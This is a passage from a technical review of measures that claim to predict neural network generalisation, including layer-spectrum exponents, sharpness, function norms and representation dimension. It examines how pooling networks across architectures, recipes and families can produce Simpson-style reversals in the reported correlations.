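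To challenge Alpha, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small fully connected networks on MNIST and reset one layer at a time to its values before training. For most layers, accuracy fell by only 1 to 7 percentage points, yet many reset layers had exponents far above 6. Replacing a layer with fresh random values instead reduced accuracy to chance but gave a similar range of exponents. It was therefore not possible to tell from a layer's exponent whether the network still worked. In two large image classifiers, the correlation between a randomised layer's exponent and the resulting accuracy was close to zero.

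These experiments refute the claim that an exponent in the good range is necessary or sufficient for a layer to function well. They count less against the correlations in the contest, because ordinary training does not produce a network with one reset layer, and a summary can be a useful marker among ordinarily trained networks even if someone can change it artificially.

Mason-Williams and colleagues came closer to the counterfactual test that Martin and Mahoney asked for. They fixed the eigenvalues of every layer throughout training, so that the exponents stayed between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20, and let the network learn only the corresponding directions. All three versions reached similar accuracy. This is direct evidence that small exponents are not required for generalisation, but it comes from one small architecture and an easy dataset. The constraint also lowered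 accuracy to about 90%, compared with 97% for ordinary training, which may have hidden a smaller effect of the exponent.

They also varied the exponents at the start of training and then trained the networks freely. Networks that began with average exponents above 6 learned well, and their exponents drifted down towards the usual range. Networks that began between 1 and 3 failed to generalise, and their exponents stayed where they were. Common initialisation methods start networks at values from which training leads into the range of 2 to 6, which may partly explain why so many good networks are found there. If the starting point influences the final exponent, networks in a collection that mixes initialisation methods could differ in Alpha for reasons unrelated to how well they learned.

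## Collections that mix architectures, optimisers or training recipes

In the contest, the reversal came from mixing networks of different depths. Mixing training recipes can also cause a reversal, even when every network shares one architecture. A recipe includes choices such as the optimiser and data augmentation, which alters the training images, for example by cropping or flipping them. Mixup, one kind of augmentation, blends two images and their labels in the same proportions.

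Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, trained 200 copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer design with skip connections, on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, augmentation and mixup, and kept only networks with at most 1% training error. They measured adaptive sharpness, which is how far the training loss can rise when each weight may change in proportion to its size. Rescaling layers does not affect adaptive sharpness but can change ordinary sharpness. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used such rescaling to build arbitrarily sharper networks that compute the same function.

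Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharper networks had clearly higher test error. When all the ResNets were pooled, Kendall's τ was 0.30 for one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 for another. The negative value is a Simpson-style reversal that neither depth nor layer rescaling can explain.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that sharpness correlated negatively with the learning rate, especially within groups of networks that share a recipe. If a larger learning rate also helps generalisation, as it often does for ResNets trained from scratch, sharpness will appear to predict generalisation. If a larger learning rate harms generalisation, the correlation will have the opposite sign.

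### Sharpness in transformers

The same study included 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. One version of sharpness had a correlation of τ = −0.68 with test error across these models. Neither version had a strong positive correlation even among transformers trained with the same recipe, so separating the recipes did not recover the trend seen in the ResNets.

Sharpness was no better at predicting test error among larger transformers. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 56 published models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. One version of sharpness split the models into two clusters, according to whether training had randomly switched off units or layers, but the clusters showed no matching difference in test error. Among 50 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed, the correlation between sharpness and error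 never exceeded 0.04, although error on one set of unusual sentences ranged from 45% to 95%.

They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, nearly all trained further on ImageNet. The flatter versions made more errors on shifted images such as sketches. Large learning rates probably explain this, because they tend to make a network flatter but also overwrite features that CLIP learned from a much larger dataset.

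Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, replied that adaptive sharpness is the wrong measure for transformers. A transformer decides which parts of its input to combine using the product of two weight matrices, W_Q and the transpose of W_K. For any invertible matrix A,

(W_Q A)(W_K A⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

One can therefore change both matrices without changing the output. Adaptive sharpness accounts for scaling individual weights, but A can also mix the columns of a matrix. For matrices with 64 columns, A has 4,096 adjustable entries, and column scaling uses only 64 of them.

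Da Silva and colleagues treat all the weight settings related by such a matrix as a single point in a curved space and perturb the network along geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in that space. A first-order approximation of these paths gives the older adaptive measures. The higher-order terms were essential, and with them the new measure correlated strongly with generalisation in both vision and language transformers.

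A strong correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap can still be negative. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) find that sharper transformers can have smaller generalisation gaps, and they cite both papers as precedents. Accounting for the symmetries may therefore make the relationship clearer without showing that flatter networks generalise better.

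Zhang and colleagues propose a summary computed from outputs. They take two inputs, blend them in varying proportions, and record how the network's output changes along the way. They then fit a sum of polynomials to that curve and compute

effective degree = |c₁| × 1 + |c₂| × 2 + |c₃| × 3 + …

where cₖ is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree k. If c₁ = 2, c₂ = 1 and the rest are zero, the effective degree is 4. A network whose output wiggles more between inputs has a higher value. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 27 combinations of settings, the effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap in accuracy.

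Zhang and colleagues also analysed CLIP models from the collection that Andriushchenko and colleagues had used. They computed a separate correlation for each training recipe, because recipes such as mixup shift both the gaps and the scale of the summaries. Among the models trained with mixup, the gap correlated negatively with sharpness and positively with effective degree. The negative correlation therefore can't come from pooling these models with those trained without mixup, but it could come from learning rate or another setting that varied within the group.

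### Clusters and a reversal in convolutional networks

Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive an exact formula for curvature in the last layer of a common type of convolutional network. For one image, the sum of the curvatures is

[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + …] × (length of the averaged feature vector)²

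where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the network gives to the classes. Their full measure also takes the size of the weights into account, and larger values mean a sharper network. The formula shows how much depends on confidence. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 make the bracket 0.18, while 0.99 and 0.01 make it 0.02. A more confident network can look nine times flatter with the same features.

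Across 84 ResNet-18 networks trained with SGD or AdamW, a variant of Adam, the measure had a Pearson correlation of 0.58 and a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with the loss gap. The networks trained with AdamW tended to be sharper and have larger gaps, so part of this correlation comes from the difference between the two optimisers.

In VGG-16, an older design without skip connections, the optimisers formed distinct clusters, with AdamW often much sharper. The pooled Pearson correlation was 0.076, which is practically no correlation, although Taleghani and colleagues count it as part of a consistent positive trend across architectures. They don't report correlations for each optimiser separately, so there could be a strong trend within each cluster that pooling obscures, or no trend at all.

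Their augmentation experiments allow a firmer conclusion. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks with each of four recipes.

| Augmentation | Mean sharpness | Mean gap (percentage points) | Correlation within recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 26.5 | 0.58 |
| Crops and flips | 4.33 | 17.9 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment | 4.69 | 17.8 | 0.70 |
| Mixup | 5.04 | 19.4 | 0.73 |

Taleghani and colleagues present the last column as evidence that the measure is robust. But the networks trained without augmentation have the lowest average sharpness and by far the largest average gap. From the published means and standard deviations, the between-group variance share is about 0.84 for sharpness and 0.96 for the gap, and the between-group correlation is about −0.91. The identity for pooled correlations then gives

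0.90 × (−0.91) + 0.08 × ρ_W

The first term is −0.82, so the pooled correlation must be strongly negative whatever the trend within recipes. With the reported correlations, it is about −0.77. Without the unaugmented networks it would be about +0.70, so this one recipe determines the sign. According to an appendix, the unaugmented networks hardly varied, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.58 in the table. If the appendix is right, the reversal would be slightly stronger, because it comes from the group means.

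Differences in confidence may explain this reversal. A network trained on altered images is often less confident on the originals, which raises p(1 − p) and therefore its measured sharpness, even though the augmentation improves its test accuracy. Mixup directly encourages lower confidence because it trains on blended labels. The same mechanism might apply to the ResNets of Andriushchenko and colleagues.

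Among models trained with mixup, sharpness correlated positively with the generalisation gap in ResNet-18 but negatively in CLIP, so knowing the recipe is not enough to predict the sign of the correlation. Architecture alone does not explain the difference, because the two studies also used different sharpness measures and starting weights.

### Judging networks by two summaries

Cheng and colleagues ask whether sharpness predicts generalisation better when combined with a measure of complexity. The PAC-Bayes bound, a result in learning theory, suggests this combination because it bounds test loss by the sum of two terms. The first is the average training loss of a randomly perturbed network, which is low when the network is flat. The second measures how far training has moved the weights from a distribution chosen in advance, and under simple assumptions it grows with the squared parameter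 norm.

Jiang and colleagues had already tested two formulas that merge sharpness and a norm into one number. Their Ψ scores were modest, at 0.360 and 0.398. AlphaHat also fixes in advance how its two parts combine. Cheng and colleagues suspected that such formulas lose information, so they kept the two quantities separate.

A pair of networks counts as a candidate if one of them has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other. That network should have the smaller generalisation gap. If its gap is larger, the pair counts as a contradiction.

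Pareto contradiction rate = contradictions / candidate pairs

Suppose four networks have the following values, with two alternative measures of complexity.

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity 1 | Complexity 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| R | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 |
| S | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

With complexity 1, P and Q are each lower than R and S on both quantities. These four candidate pairs are all in the right order, so the rate is 0%. P and Q are not a candidate pair, because Q is flatter but more complex. With complexity 2, the candidate pairs are Q and P, S and R, and Q and R. The first two are in the wrong order, because Q has a larger gap than P and S has a larger gap than R, so the rate is 2/3 (66.7%). Summaries unrelated to the gap would give about 50%.

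Cheng and colleagues use a form of sharpness that tests the loss some distance away from the trained weights. They change each weight at random by an amount whose standard deviation is σ times the weight's own size, and compute

finite-scale sharpness = average rise in training loss / σ²

As σ approaches zero, this quantity approaches half the trace of the Hessian, rescaled by the size of the weights. The main results use σ = 0.50, which typically changes each weight by about half its size.

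The scale σ can change which network counts as flatter. Suppose a random change ε raises the loss of one network by ε² and that of another by 8ε⁴. The finite-scale sharpness is 1 for the first network at every σ, but 24σ² for the second. The second network therefore looks much flatter at σ = 0.05, where its value is 0.06, and much sharper at σ = 0.50, where its value is 6. In ResNet18 networks without normalisation layers, replacing the ordinary trace with the finite-scale version reduced the contradiction rate from 49.5% to 3.4%, with the parameter norm as the complexity measure.

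Their other main innovation is the function norm, which measures complexity from a network's outputs. To compute it, they record the network's score for every class on a fixed set of images, subtract each image's average score, and take the square root of the sum of the squared results. For example, if the scores are 5, 2 and 2 for one image and 1, 4 and 1 for another, subtracting the averages of 3 and 2 leaves 2, −1 and −1 for the first and −1, 2 and −1 for the second. The function norm is then √12, or about 3.5. Adding 10 to every score for an image would not change the predicted probabilities or the norm.

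### From single settings to mixed collections

In each setting, Cheng and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. They then pooled the networks from several settings. The table gives contradiction rates for finite-scale sharpness paired with each norm.

| Collection | Networks | Rate with parameter norm | Rate with function norm | R² with function norm |
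|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.95 |
| VGG13 | 34 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 0.97 |
| ResNet18, no normalisation | 58 | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.85 |
| VGG13, no normalisation | 30 | 3.0% | 3.4% | 0.85 |
| **Mixed four** (all of the above) | 152 | 29.9% | 2.1% | 0.88 |
| **Mixed three** (ResNet18, VGG13, WideResNet) | 88 | 9.2% | 3.0% | 0.92 |
| **Mixed six** (mixed four plus WideResNet with and without normalisation) | 223 | 30.7% | 2.7% | 0.87 |
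| **Mixed eight** (mixed four trained with SGD and AdamW) | 309 | 27.0% | 6.6% | 0.32 |

All the networks outside the mixed eight were trained with SGD. The ResNet18 and VGG13 networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and WideResNet classifies CIFAR-100 images.

Pooling the four settings raises the contradiction rate for the parameter norm to 29.9%, from at most 6.0% in each setting separately. Pooling has almost no effect on the rate for the function norm.

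A low contradiction rate does not mean that a pair of summaries orders most networks correctly, because it ignores every pair of networks on which the summaries disagree. Cheng and colleagues also report how often each summary is wrong by itself. A candidate pair in the wrong order counts towards both error rates, and a pair on which the summaries disagree counts towards exactly one. It follows that

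share of pairs judged = (1 − error of sharpness − error of complexity) / (1 − 2 × contradiction rate)

In the four mixed collections, finite-scale sharpness alone is wrong on 36.1% of pairs and the function norm alone on 12.0%. Combining them reduces the error rate to 2.1%, but one drawback is that it gives a prediction for only about 54% of pairs.

By the same arithmetic, about 73% of all pairs in the mixed four come from different settings. Among the candidate pairs from different settings, the contradiction rate is only about 2% with the function norm but roughly 38% with the parameter norm, which is not much better than guessing.

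Mixing architectures is probably not the main cause. The three mixed collections span three architectures and two datasets, yet the rate with the parameter norm is only 9.2%. All of their networks have normalisation layers, and the rate is much higher in collections that combine networks with and without them. Zhang and Louis had shown that normalisation lets the weights grow without changing the function, so parameter norms are not always comparable between the two kinds of network.

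When the eight settings are mixed, finite-scale sharpness and the function norm still order most candidate pairs correctly, but a linear formula based on them has an R² of only 0.32. R² was between 0.70 and 0.97 in the separate settings and 0.88 for the four SGD settings together. The relationship therefore seems to differ between optimisers, so a single line fitted to both would predict the size of a new network's generalisation gap poorly.

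Judging by R² alone would favour a different summary, the path norm, which has an R² of 0.61 in the mixed eight but a contradiction rate of 25.8%. Zhang and Louis found the path norm very sensitive to the optimiser.

A good pooled result can also hide a failure in one group. WideResNet without normalisation is the one setting that Cheng and colleagues could not explain. Finite-scale sharpness and the function norm have a contradiction rate of 31.3% there, and even the best combination in the paper has a rate of 27.7%. The mixed six include all 47 of these networks, yet their rate is 2.7%. Pairs within the WideResNet group make up only 4% of all pairs in the mixed six, but at a contradiction rate of 31.3% they would account for about half of the contradictions. The pooled rate would therefore badly mislead someone tuning that architecture.

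### Why a summary of outputs might survive pooling

Cheng and colleagues favour the function norm because different sets of weights can compute the same function, and the function norm is the same for all of them. It is also easier to compare across architectures. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers output the same number of scores for the same images, however many weights they have, whereas a parameter norm sums over weights whose number depends on the architecture.

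Immunity to rescaling does not by itself prevent contradictions. The path norm and the product of spectral norms are both immune, but when paired with finite-scale sharpness they have contradiction rates of 36.8% and 28.2% in the mixed four, about as bad as the parameter norm.

Another possible reason the function norm predicts the generalisation gap well is that both grow with the network's confidence, which would make the result less impressive. The gap in these experiments is a difference in loss, and loss depends on the size of the class scores. Suppose a two-class classifier gets every training image right and 10% of test images wrong, always with a difference of 5 between its two scores. Its training loss is about 0.007 and its gap is 0.50. Doubling every score leaves the predictions unchanged, but it roughly doubles the loss on each mistake, so the gap rises to 1.00. The function norm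 doubles too, and this connection between the norm and the gap would hold in any architecture.

Comparisons across datasets have a similar weakness. A CIFAR-100 classifier produces 100 scores for each image instead of 10, which tends to increase its function norm. If the gap is also larger on the harder dataset, function norm and gap would correlate across the mixed six even if they were unrelated among networks trained on the same data.

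Repeating the analysis with the accuracy gap would help decide between these explanations, because doubling the scores doesn't change accuracy. If the function norm then did as badly as the parameter norm in the mixed four, its advantage would have come from confidence. Rescaling each network's layers to a standard balance before computing the parameter norm would test whether the norm fails because layers can be rescaled freely. If the contradiction rate stayed near 30%, that explanation would be wrong.

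Effective degree, which is also computed from outputs, could provide a broader test of whether such summaries still track the gap when recipes are combined. One version is divided by the sum of the coefficients' sizes, so it does not change when the scores double. Zhang and colleagues compared effective degree with the accuracy gap, but they kept the CLIP recipes apart because recipes shift the scale of the summaries. Their results therefore do not show whether the correlation holds across recipes. If it collapsed or reversed when the recipes were combined, computing a summary from outputs would not be enough to prevent that failure.

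## Surveys of public pretrained networks and the dimension of their representations

Training hundreds of networks to test one summary takes a lot of compute. Researchers can instead download networks that other people have trained, compute the summary for each, and correlate it with the reported accuracy. Martin and Mahoney used this method in their early surveys with AlphaHat. Public networks rarely come with their training losses, so the target is usually test accuracy rather than the generalisation gap.

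The main weakness of a survey is that its networks are not a random sample. Torchvision, a widely used library of image classifiers, includes both SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet, which are small enough for phones, and much larger recent designs such as ConvNeXt and Swin. Newer architectures tend to come with newer training recipes, and some with far more training data. Any summary that distinguishes recent networks from old ones will therefore correlate with accuracy.

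### Fifty-two image classifiers

Yadav took 52 torchvision classifiers from 13 architecture families, fed each one 2,000 images and computed the effective dimension of its layers. One summary is the effective dimension of the final representation. Another is total compression:

compression = ln(effective dimension of the last layer / effective dimension of the first layer)

A network that goes from 100 to 10 has a compression of −2.3. More negative values mean that the network reduces the dimension more.

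Larger networks are usually more accurate, so Yadav also reports partial correlations controlling for network size. Each is the correlation between the errors of two fitted lines, one predicting the summary from the logarithm of the number of weights and the other predicting accuracy from the same logarithm.

| Summary | Correlation with accuracy, ImageNet | Partial, ImageNet | Correlation with accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Partial, CIFAR-10 |
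|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output effective dimension | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Total compression | −0.65 | −0.71 | −0.64 | −0.72 |
| Largest dimension in any layer | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Smallest dimension in any layer | −0.51 | −0.39 | −0.51 | −0.39 |
| Depth | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Yadav's headline figure of 0.75 comes from the CIFAR-10 images. The paper does not explain how classifiers trained on ImageNet labels were scored on those images, so the ImageNet columns are easier to interpret.

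Yadav emphasises that the correlation between output dimension and accuracy grows after controlling for size. This shows that dimension is not just a proxy for the number of weights, but the increase is not extra evidence that dimension predicts accuracy. If size had a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy and none with dimension, controlling for size would raise a correlation of 0.50 between dimension and accuracy to 0.50/0.8, or about 0.62, only because less variation in accuracy would be left to explain.

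The number of weights is also a poor proxy for architecture. The VGG networks have 133 to 144 million weights and accuracies of 69% to 74%, while the EfficientNetV2 networks have 21 to 119 million weights and accuracies of 82% to 86%. Yadav does not control for family or depth. Depth alone, which can be found by counting layers, has a correlation of 0.64 with ImageNet accuracy. This is higher than the correlation for output dimension and about as strong as the one for compression.

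Compression may partly measure how a network's first layer is designed. It is the logarithm of the last layer's dimension minus the logarithm of the first layer's. More accurate networks tend to have a larger last-layer dimension but lower compression, so their first-layer dimension must rise even faster with accuracy. Designs differ most visibly in the first layer, where a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and a ResNet slides small filters across it.

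### Is there a trend within families?

Yadav lists the lowest and highest accuracy in each family. If the other networks are spread evenly between these extremes, about 87% of the variance in accuracy lies between families. If the same share of the variance in output dimension lies between families, the correlation of 0.50 would be compatible with any within-family correlation from −1 to +1, by the identity for pooled correlations. Yadav colours the scatter plots by family but reports no within-family correlation for the 52 networks.

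In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Yadav trained 11 networks on CIFAR-10, including four ResNets, two VGGs and two MobileNets. The published values give a pooled correlation of 0.98 between output dimension and accuracy, and a within-family correlation of 0.88 for these eight networks. Seven of the eight same-family pairs are in the expected order. These results are encouraging, but eight networks are too few to establish a trend for 13 families.

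Results from other networks in the paper suggest the opposite. Yadav trained new copies of three of the same architectures on CIFAR-10 for the intervention experiments described below, and these copies were less accurate.

| Architecture | More accurate copy | Its dimension | Less accurate copy | Its dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.4% | 4.1 | 86.8% | 9.8 |
| ResNet34 | 94.6% | 3.8 | 85.9% | 9.2 |
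| DenseNet121 | 95.3% | 4.2 | 88.4% | 10.0 |

In every row, the less accurate copy has more than twice the dimension of the more accurate one. The two experiments may have measured slightly different layers, which would make the values incomparable. If they measured the same layer, the trend within an architecture depends on which part of the training changes.

### Interventions that change the dimension

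Yadav uses two interventions to argue that dimension affects accuracy. One adds random noise to the activations of a trained network's penultimate layer. Across three networks and several noise levels, the change in effective dimension correlated with the change in accuracy at −0.94.

Noise raises the effective dimension for a simple arithmetical reason. Suppose a layer has 512 units, and its activations have variance 1 along ten directions and do not vary along the others, so the effective dimension is 10. Independent noise with variance 0.1 in every unit adds 0.1 to all 512 eigenvalues. The effective dimension becomes

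(10 × 1.1 + 502 × 0.1)² / (10 × 1.1² + 502 × 0.1²) ≈ 219

The noise also obscures the differences between classes, which lowers accuracy. Because the noise causes both changes, dimension and accuracy would correlate even if dimension had no effect on accuracy. Yadav repeated the test with four kinds of noise and found strong correlations each time, but this explanation applies to all of them.

In ResNet18, the strongest noise raised the dimension by 219 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. In DenseNet121, it raised the dimension by 666 and lowered accuracy by 75.7 points, about 17 times as much per unit of dimension. If the increase in dimension itself caused the loss of accuracy, the loss per unit should be roughly equal in both networks. The survey is also evidence against this explanation, because networks with larger output dimensions were more accurate.

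The other intervention keeps only the directions along which the activations vary most. With 9 of ResNet18's 512 directions, the effective dimension fell from 9.8 to 8.1 and accuracy fell by at most 0.15 points. Yadav calls this an improvement in geometry, but accuracy did not improve, so the experiment shows that the discarded directions hardly mattered for classification. With 8 directions, the three networks lost between 2.1 and 3.2 points, probably because the centres of ten classes normally span nine directions, and keeping only eight discards information that distinguishes some classes.

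### The sign changes for text

Yadav also examined eight text classifiers trained on SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Classifiers with a larger output dimension tended to be less accurate (r = −0.96), and the correlation was still −0.90 after controlling for size. Among four models trained on MNLI, a task with three classes, the correlation was −0.94.

The number of classes may explain why these signs differ from those for ImageNet. If a network mapped every example to the centre of its class, and the centres of K equally common classes were equally far apart, the effective dimension would be K − 1. That is 1 for SST-2, 2 for MNLI and 999 for ImageNet. The best SST-2 model has a dimension of 1.27 and the worst 4.43. On MNLI the best has 1.89 and the worst 5.21. As a network separates its classes better, its dimension may therefore fall towards K − 1 on the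 text tasks and rise towards it on ImageNet. This does not explain the two sets of CIFAR-10 copies, but it is a reason not to expect the same sign for all tasks.

Yadav reports a correlation of 0.69 between compression and "representation quality" across 15 text-generating language models, but did not measure the models' accuracy. "Quality" here means output dimension, which is part of the formula for compression. If the logarithms of the first and last dimensions were unrelated and equally variable, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of 0.71 between compression and the logarithm of the last dimension.

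### Dimension within classes and accuracy on new classes

Chou and colleagues measured the dimension of each class separately, mainly to predict accuracy on new classes. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several learning rates, weight decays and random seeds, froze them, and trained only a new linear classifier on the features they produced for the classes of CIFAR-100. Within each architecture, networks with a larger effective dimension on the CIFAR-10 classes were more accurate on the CIFAR-100 classes. The correlations on their conference poster range from 0.68 for EfficientNet to 0.95 for DenseNet. The poster also includes a sentence saying that larger dimensions indicate failure, but its plots and the full paper show the reverse. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry* also links compressed classes to poor performance on new ones.

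Their theory helps explain why compression can help on familiar classes and hurt on new ones. They consider projecting the features onto fewer and fewer random directions, and ask how many directions are needed for the classes to remain separable by a flat boundary at least half the time:

directions needed = number of classes × dimension / [utility × (1 + 1/radius²)]

The radius measures how spread out each class is relative to its centre, and the utility, between 0 and 1, measures how efficiently the network has compressed it. With two classes, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, reducing the dimension from 10 to 8 lowers the number from 11.1 to 8.9, so the familiar classes become easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suggest that the network has done this by relying on fewer features, and that new classes would have needed some of the features it stopped using.

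They limit the claim to networks that do about equally well on familiar classes, because untrained networks have very high dimensions but generalise badly. The pattern also does not extend to corrupted images of those classes, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

Chou and colleagues then studied public networks from Torchvision, which offers two sets of weights for each of 20 architectures. The newer set always has higher ImageNet accuracy. Their rule is to prefer the set with the higher dimension and utility. They list 14 architectures for which this rule favours one set, and they tested both sets on nine datasets with new classes, such as flowers, cars and aircraft. The preferred set was better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%).

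In 13 of the 14 pairs, however, the rule picked the older weights. Always picking the older weights, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The rule differs from this baseline only on one WideResNet, so the comparisons provide much less evidence about dimension than one would expect from their number.

The same table contains a Simpson-style reversal that Chou and colleagues do not discuss. The correlations below are between each network's effective dimension and its mean accuracy over the nine datasets.

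| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All 28 sets of weights, pooled | −0.26 |
| Within architectures | +0.63 |
| Between architecture means | −0.65 |
| The 22 convolutional networks, pooled | +0.45 |

Three vision transformers determine the sign of the pooled correlation. They have fairly low dimensions and by far the best accuracy on new classes, averaging 76% to 80% against at most 67% for the convolutional networks. Architecture may not be the reason, because these transformers also had much more varied training data. Their weights come from SWAG, a project that pretrained its models on billions of Instagram photographs. The rule worked less well for them, with 12 of 27 comparisons correct.

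### Intrinsic dimension and the generalisation gap

Some researchers use intrinsic dimension instead, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe a point's position among its neighbours. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates each point, but an effective dimension of 2, because they vary equally along two directions. A common estimate looks at the distances T₁, T₂, … from a point to its K nearest neighbours:

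intrinsic dimension = 1 / average of ln(T_K / T_j), for j = 1 to K − 1

If a point's three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms of 4/1 and 4/2 are 1.39 and 0.69, and the estimated dimension is about 1. If the distances are 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is about 2. In higher dimensions, a point's neighbours tend to lie at more similar distances.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, reported that lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer predicts higher test accuracy. Yadav cites this work as a precedent, although the trend across the 52 classifiers has the opposite sign. Ansuini and colleagues also state that linear estimates of dimension, such as those based on principal components, do not reproduce their result. Effective dimension is one such estimate.

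Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, offer a theoretical reason to expect smaller generalisation gaps at lower dimensions. A sample of n points represents a distribution of intrinsic dimension d with an error that shrinks roughly as

n^(−1/d)

With 10,000 points, this term is 0.16 for d = 5 and 0.63 for d = 20. Their upper limit on the gap multiplies such a term by the sensitivity of the later layers (how much they can amplify a small change) and adds terms for label noise.

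The theorem assumes that the network is fixed before the sample is drawn, which is true for held-out data but not for the training images. For a fixed network and a bounded loss, standard statistical results already guarantee that the average loss on a sample of size n approaches the true average at a rate of about 1/√n, whatever the dimension. The theorem therefore does not explain why a network does worse on new data than on its training data.

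In the main experiment, Yu, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned five ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that a higher final-layer intrinsic dimension was associated with a larger generalisation gap. The main text defines this gap using training and test loss, but the appendix mentions validation and test loss. More importantly, each data point is one class in one network, so the 50 points for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100 come from five networks per dataset.

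Suppose that in each of two networks, cats have a dimension of 12 and a gap of 0.5, while ships have a dimension of 8 and a gap of 0.1. The four points are perfectly correlated, but both networks have the same dimensions and gaps, so the correlation is no evidence that dimension predicts which network generalises better. It shows that classes with more complicated representations have larger gaps, perhaps because some classes are harder. Comparing networks would require averaging over the classes, which leaves five points in the actual data, one per network.

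The researchers had no training losses for larger public models, so they used test accuracy instead. Lower intrinsic dimension went with higher accuracy among ten ConvNeXt networks and among 12 language models. The ConvNeXt networks share a design but range in size from "Nano" to "XXLarge", and the most accurate one was also pretrained differently from the smallest, so size and training data could explain the trend among them.

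Yu, Ouyang and colleagues also narrowed one layer of a small fully connected network from 100 units to 10. This steadily lowered the intrinsic dimension but increased the network's estimated sensitivity, and the generalisation gap did not steadily shrink. Narrowing the layer is a better test than adding noise because the networks were trained at each width, and the result does not support the idea that lowering the dimension is enough to improve generalisation.

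### Targets, measures and groupings

| Study | What is compared | Dimension | Target | Larger dimension goes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav | 52 classifiers, 13 families | Effective, all classes together | ImageNet accuracy | Higher accuracy |
| Chou and colleagues | Networks of one architecture | Effective, within classes | Accuracy on new classes | Higher accuracy |
| Chou and colleagues | 14 pairs of public weights | Effective, within classes | ImageNet accuracy | Lower accuracy in 13 pairs |
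| Yu, Ouyang and colleagues | Classes in five ResNets | Intrinsic, within classes | Generalisation gap | Larger gap |
| Yu, Ouyang and colleagues | Ten ConvNeXt networks | Intrinsic | ImageNet accuracy | Lower accuracy |

Some of these signs may differ because the targets differ. A network can have both the highest accuracy and the largest gap, so Yadav's result does not contradict the one for the ResNet classes. It is also consistent for the newer torchvision weights to do better on ImageNet and worse on new classes. But the three rows with ImageNet accuracy as their target still differ in sign.

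The choice of measure probably matters there. Across the 28 sets of weights that Chou and colleagues list, the within-class dimension has a correlation of −0.70 with ImageNet accuracy, whereas Yadav found +0.50 for the dimension of all classes together, also in torchvision networks. The two dimensions can easily rank networks differently. Suppose one network's class centres vary along nine directions with variance 1, and each class varies along a single further direction with variance 0.1. In a second network, the centres vary along two directions and each class varies along 20 others, with the same variances. The first network has the higher overall dimension (9.2 against 7.3) but the lower within-class dimension (1 against 20).

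Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on neighbourhood size. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, found that lower dimension goes with higher ImageNet accuracy across public vision models, most strongly for small neighbourhoods. The same group's study of ResNet classes found that larger neighbourhoods predict the gap better. These results may be compatible, because even a large neighbourhood inside one class is small compared with the whole dataset. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) notes, from earlier work, that nearest-neighbour estimates can rise from layer to layer even when the underlying dimension cannot, because the network stretches distances unevenly.

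The difference could also come from how the networks are grouped, since Yadav's correlation combines networks from 13 families while the ConvNeXt networks belong to one. To separate the effects of measure and grouping, one could compute all three kinds of dimension on the same 52 networks and correlate each with accuracy across and within families.

### Why 52 networks are not 52 observations

Yadav's significance tests treat the 52 classifiers as independent. Adding a slightly altered copy of each network would give the survey 104 rows and smaller p-values but almost no new information. Networks in the same family resemble such copies to some extent, because they share a design and often a training recipe. The two SqueezeNets, for example, have accuracies of 58.1% and 58.2%.

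Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) found evidence that this similarity goes beyond accuracy in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. They studied 43 torchvision classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each pair of categories, such as cars and boats, they found the direction in a network's features that best separates the two and recorded each image's position along it. They then correlated these positions between networks. The correlations were much higher between networks from the same family than between networks from different families, so networks in the same family were more alike in which images were clear examples and which were borderline.

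The table shows roughly how much this could matter. It gives approximate 95% intervals for the ImageNet correlations, first treating each network as an independent observation, then keeping the same correlations but assuming only 13 observations, one per family.

| Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Value | 52 observations | 13 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output dimension | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | −0.07 to 0.82 |
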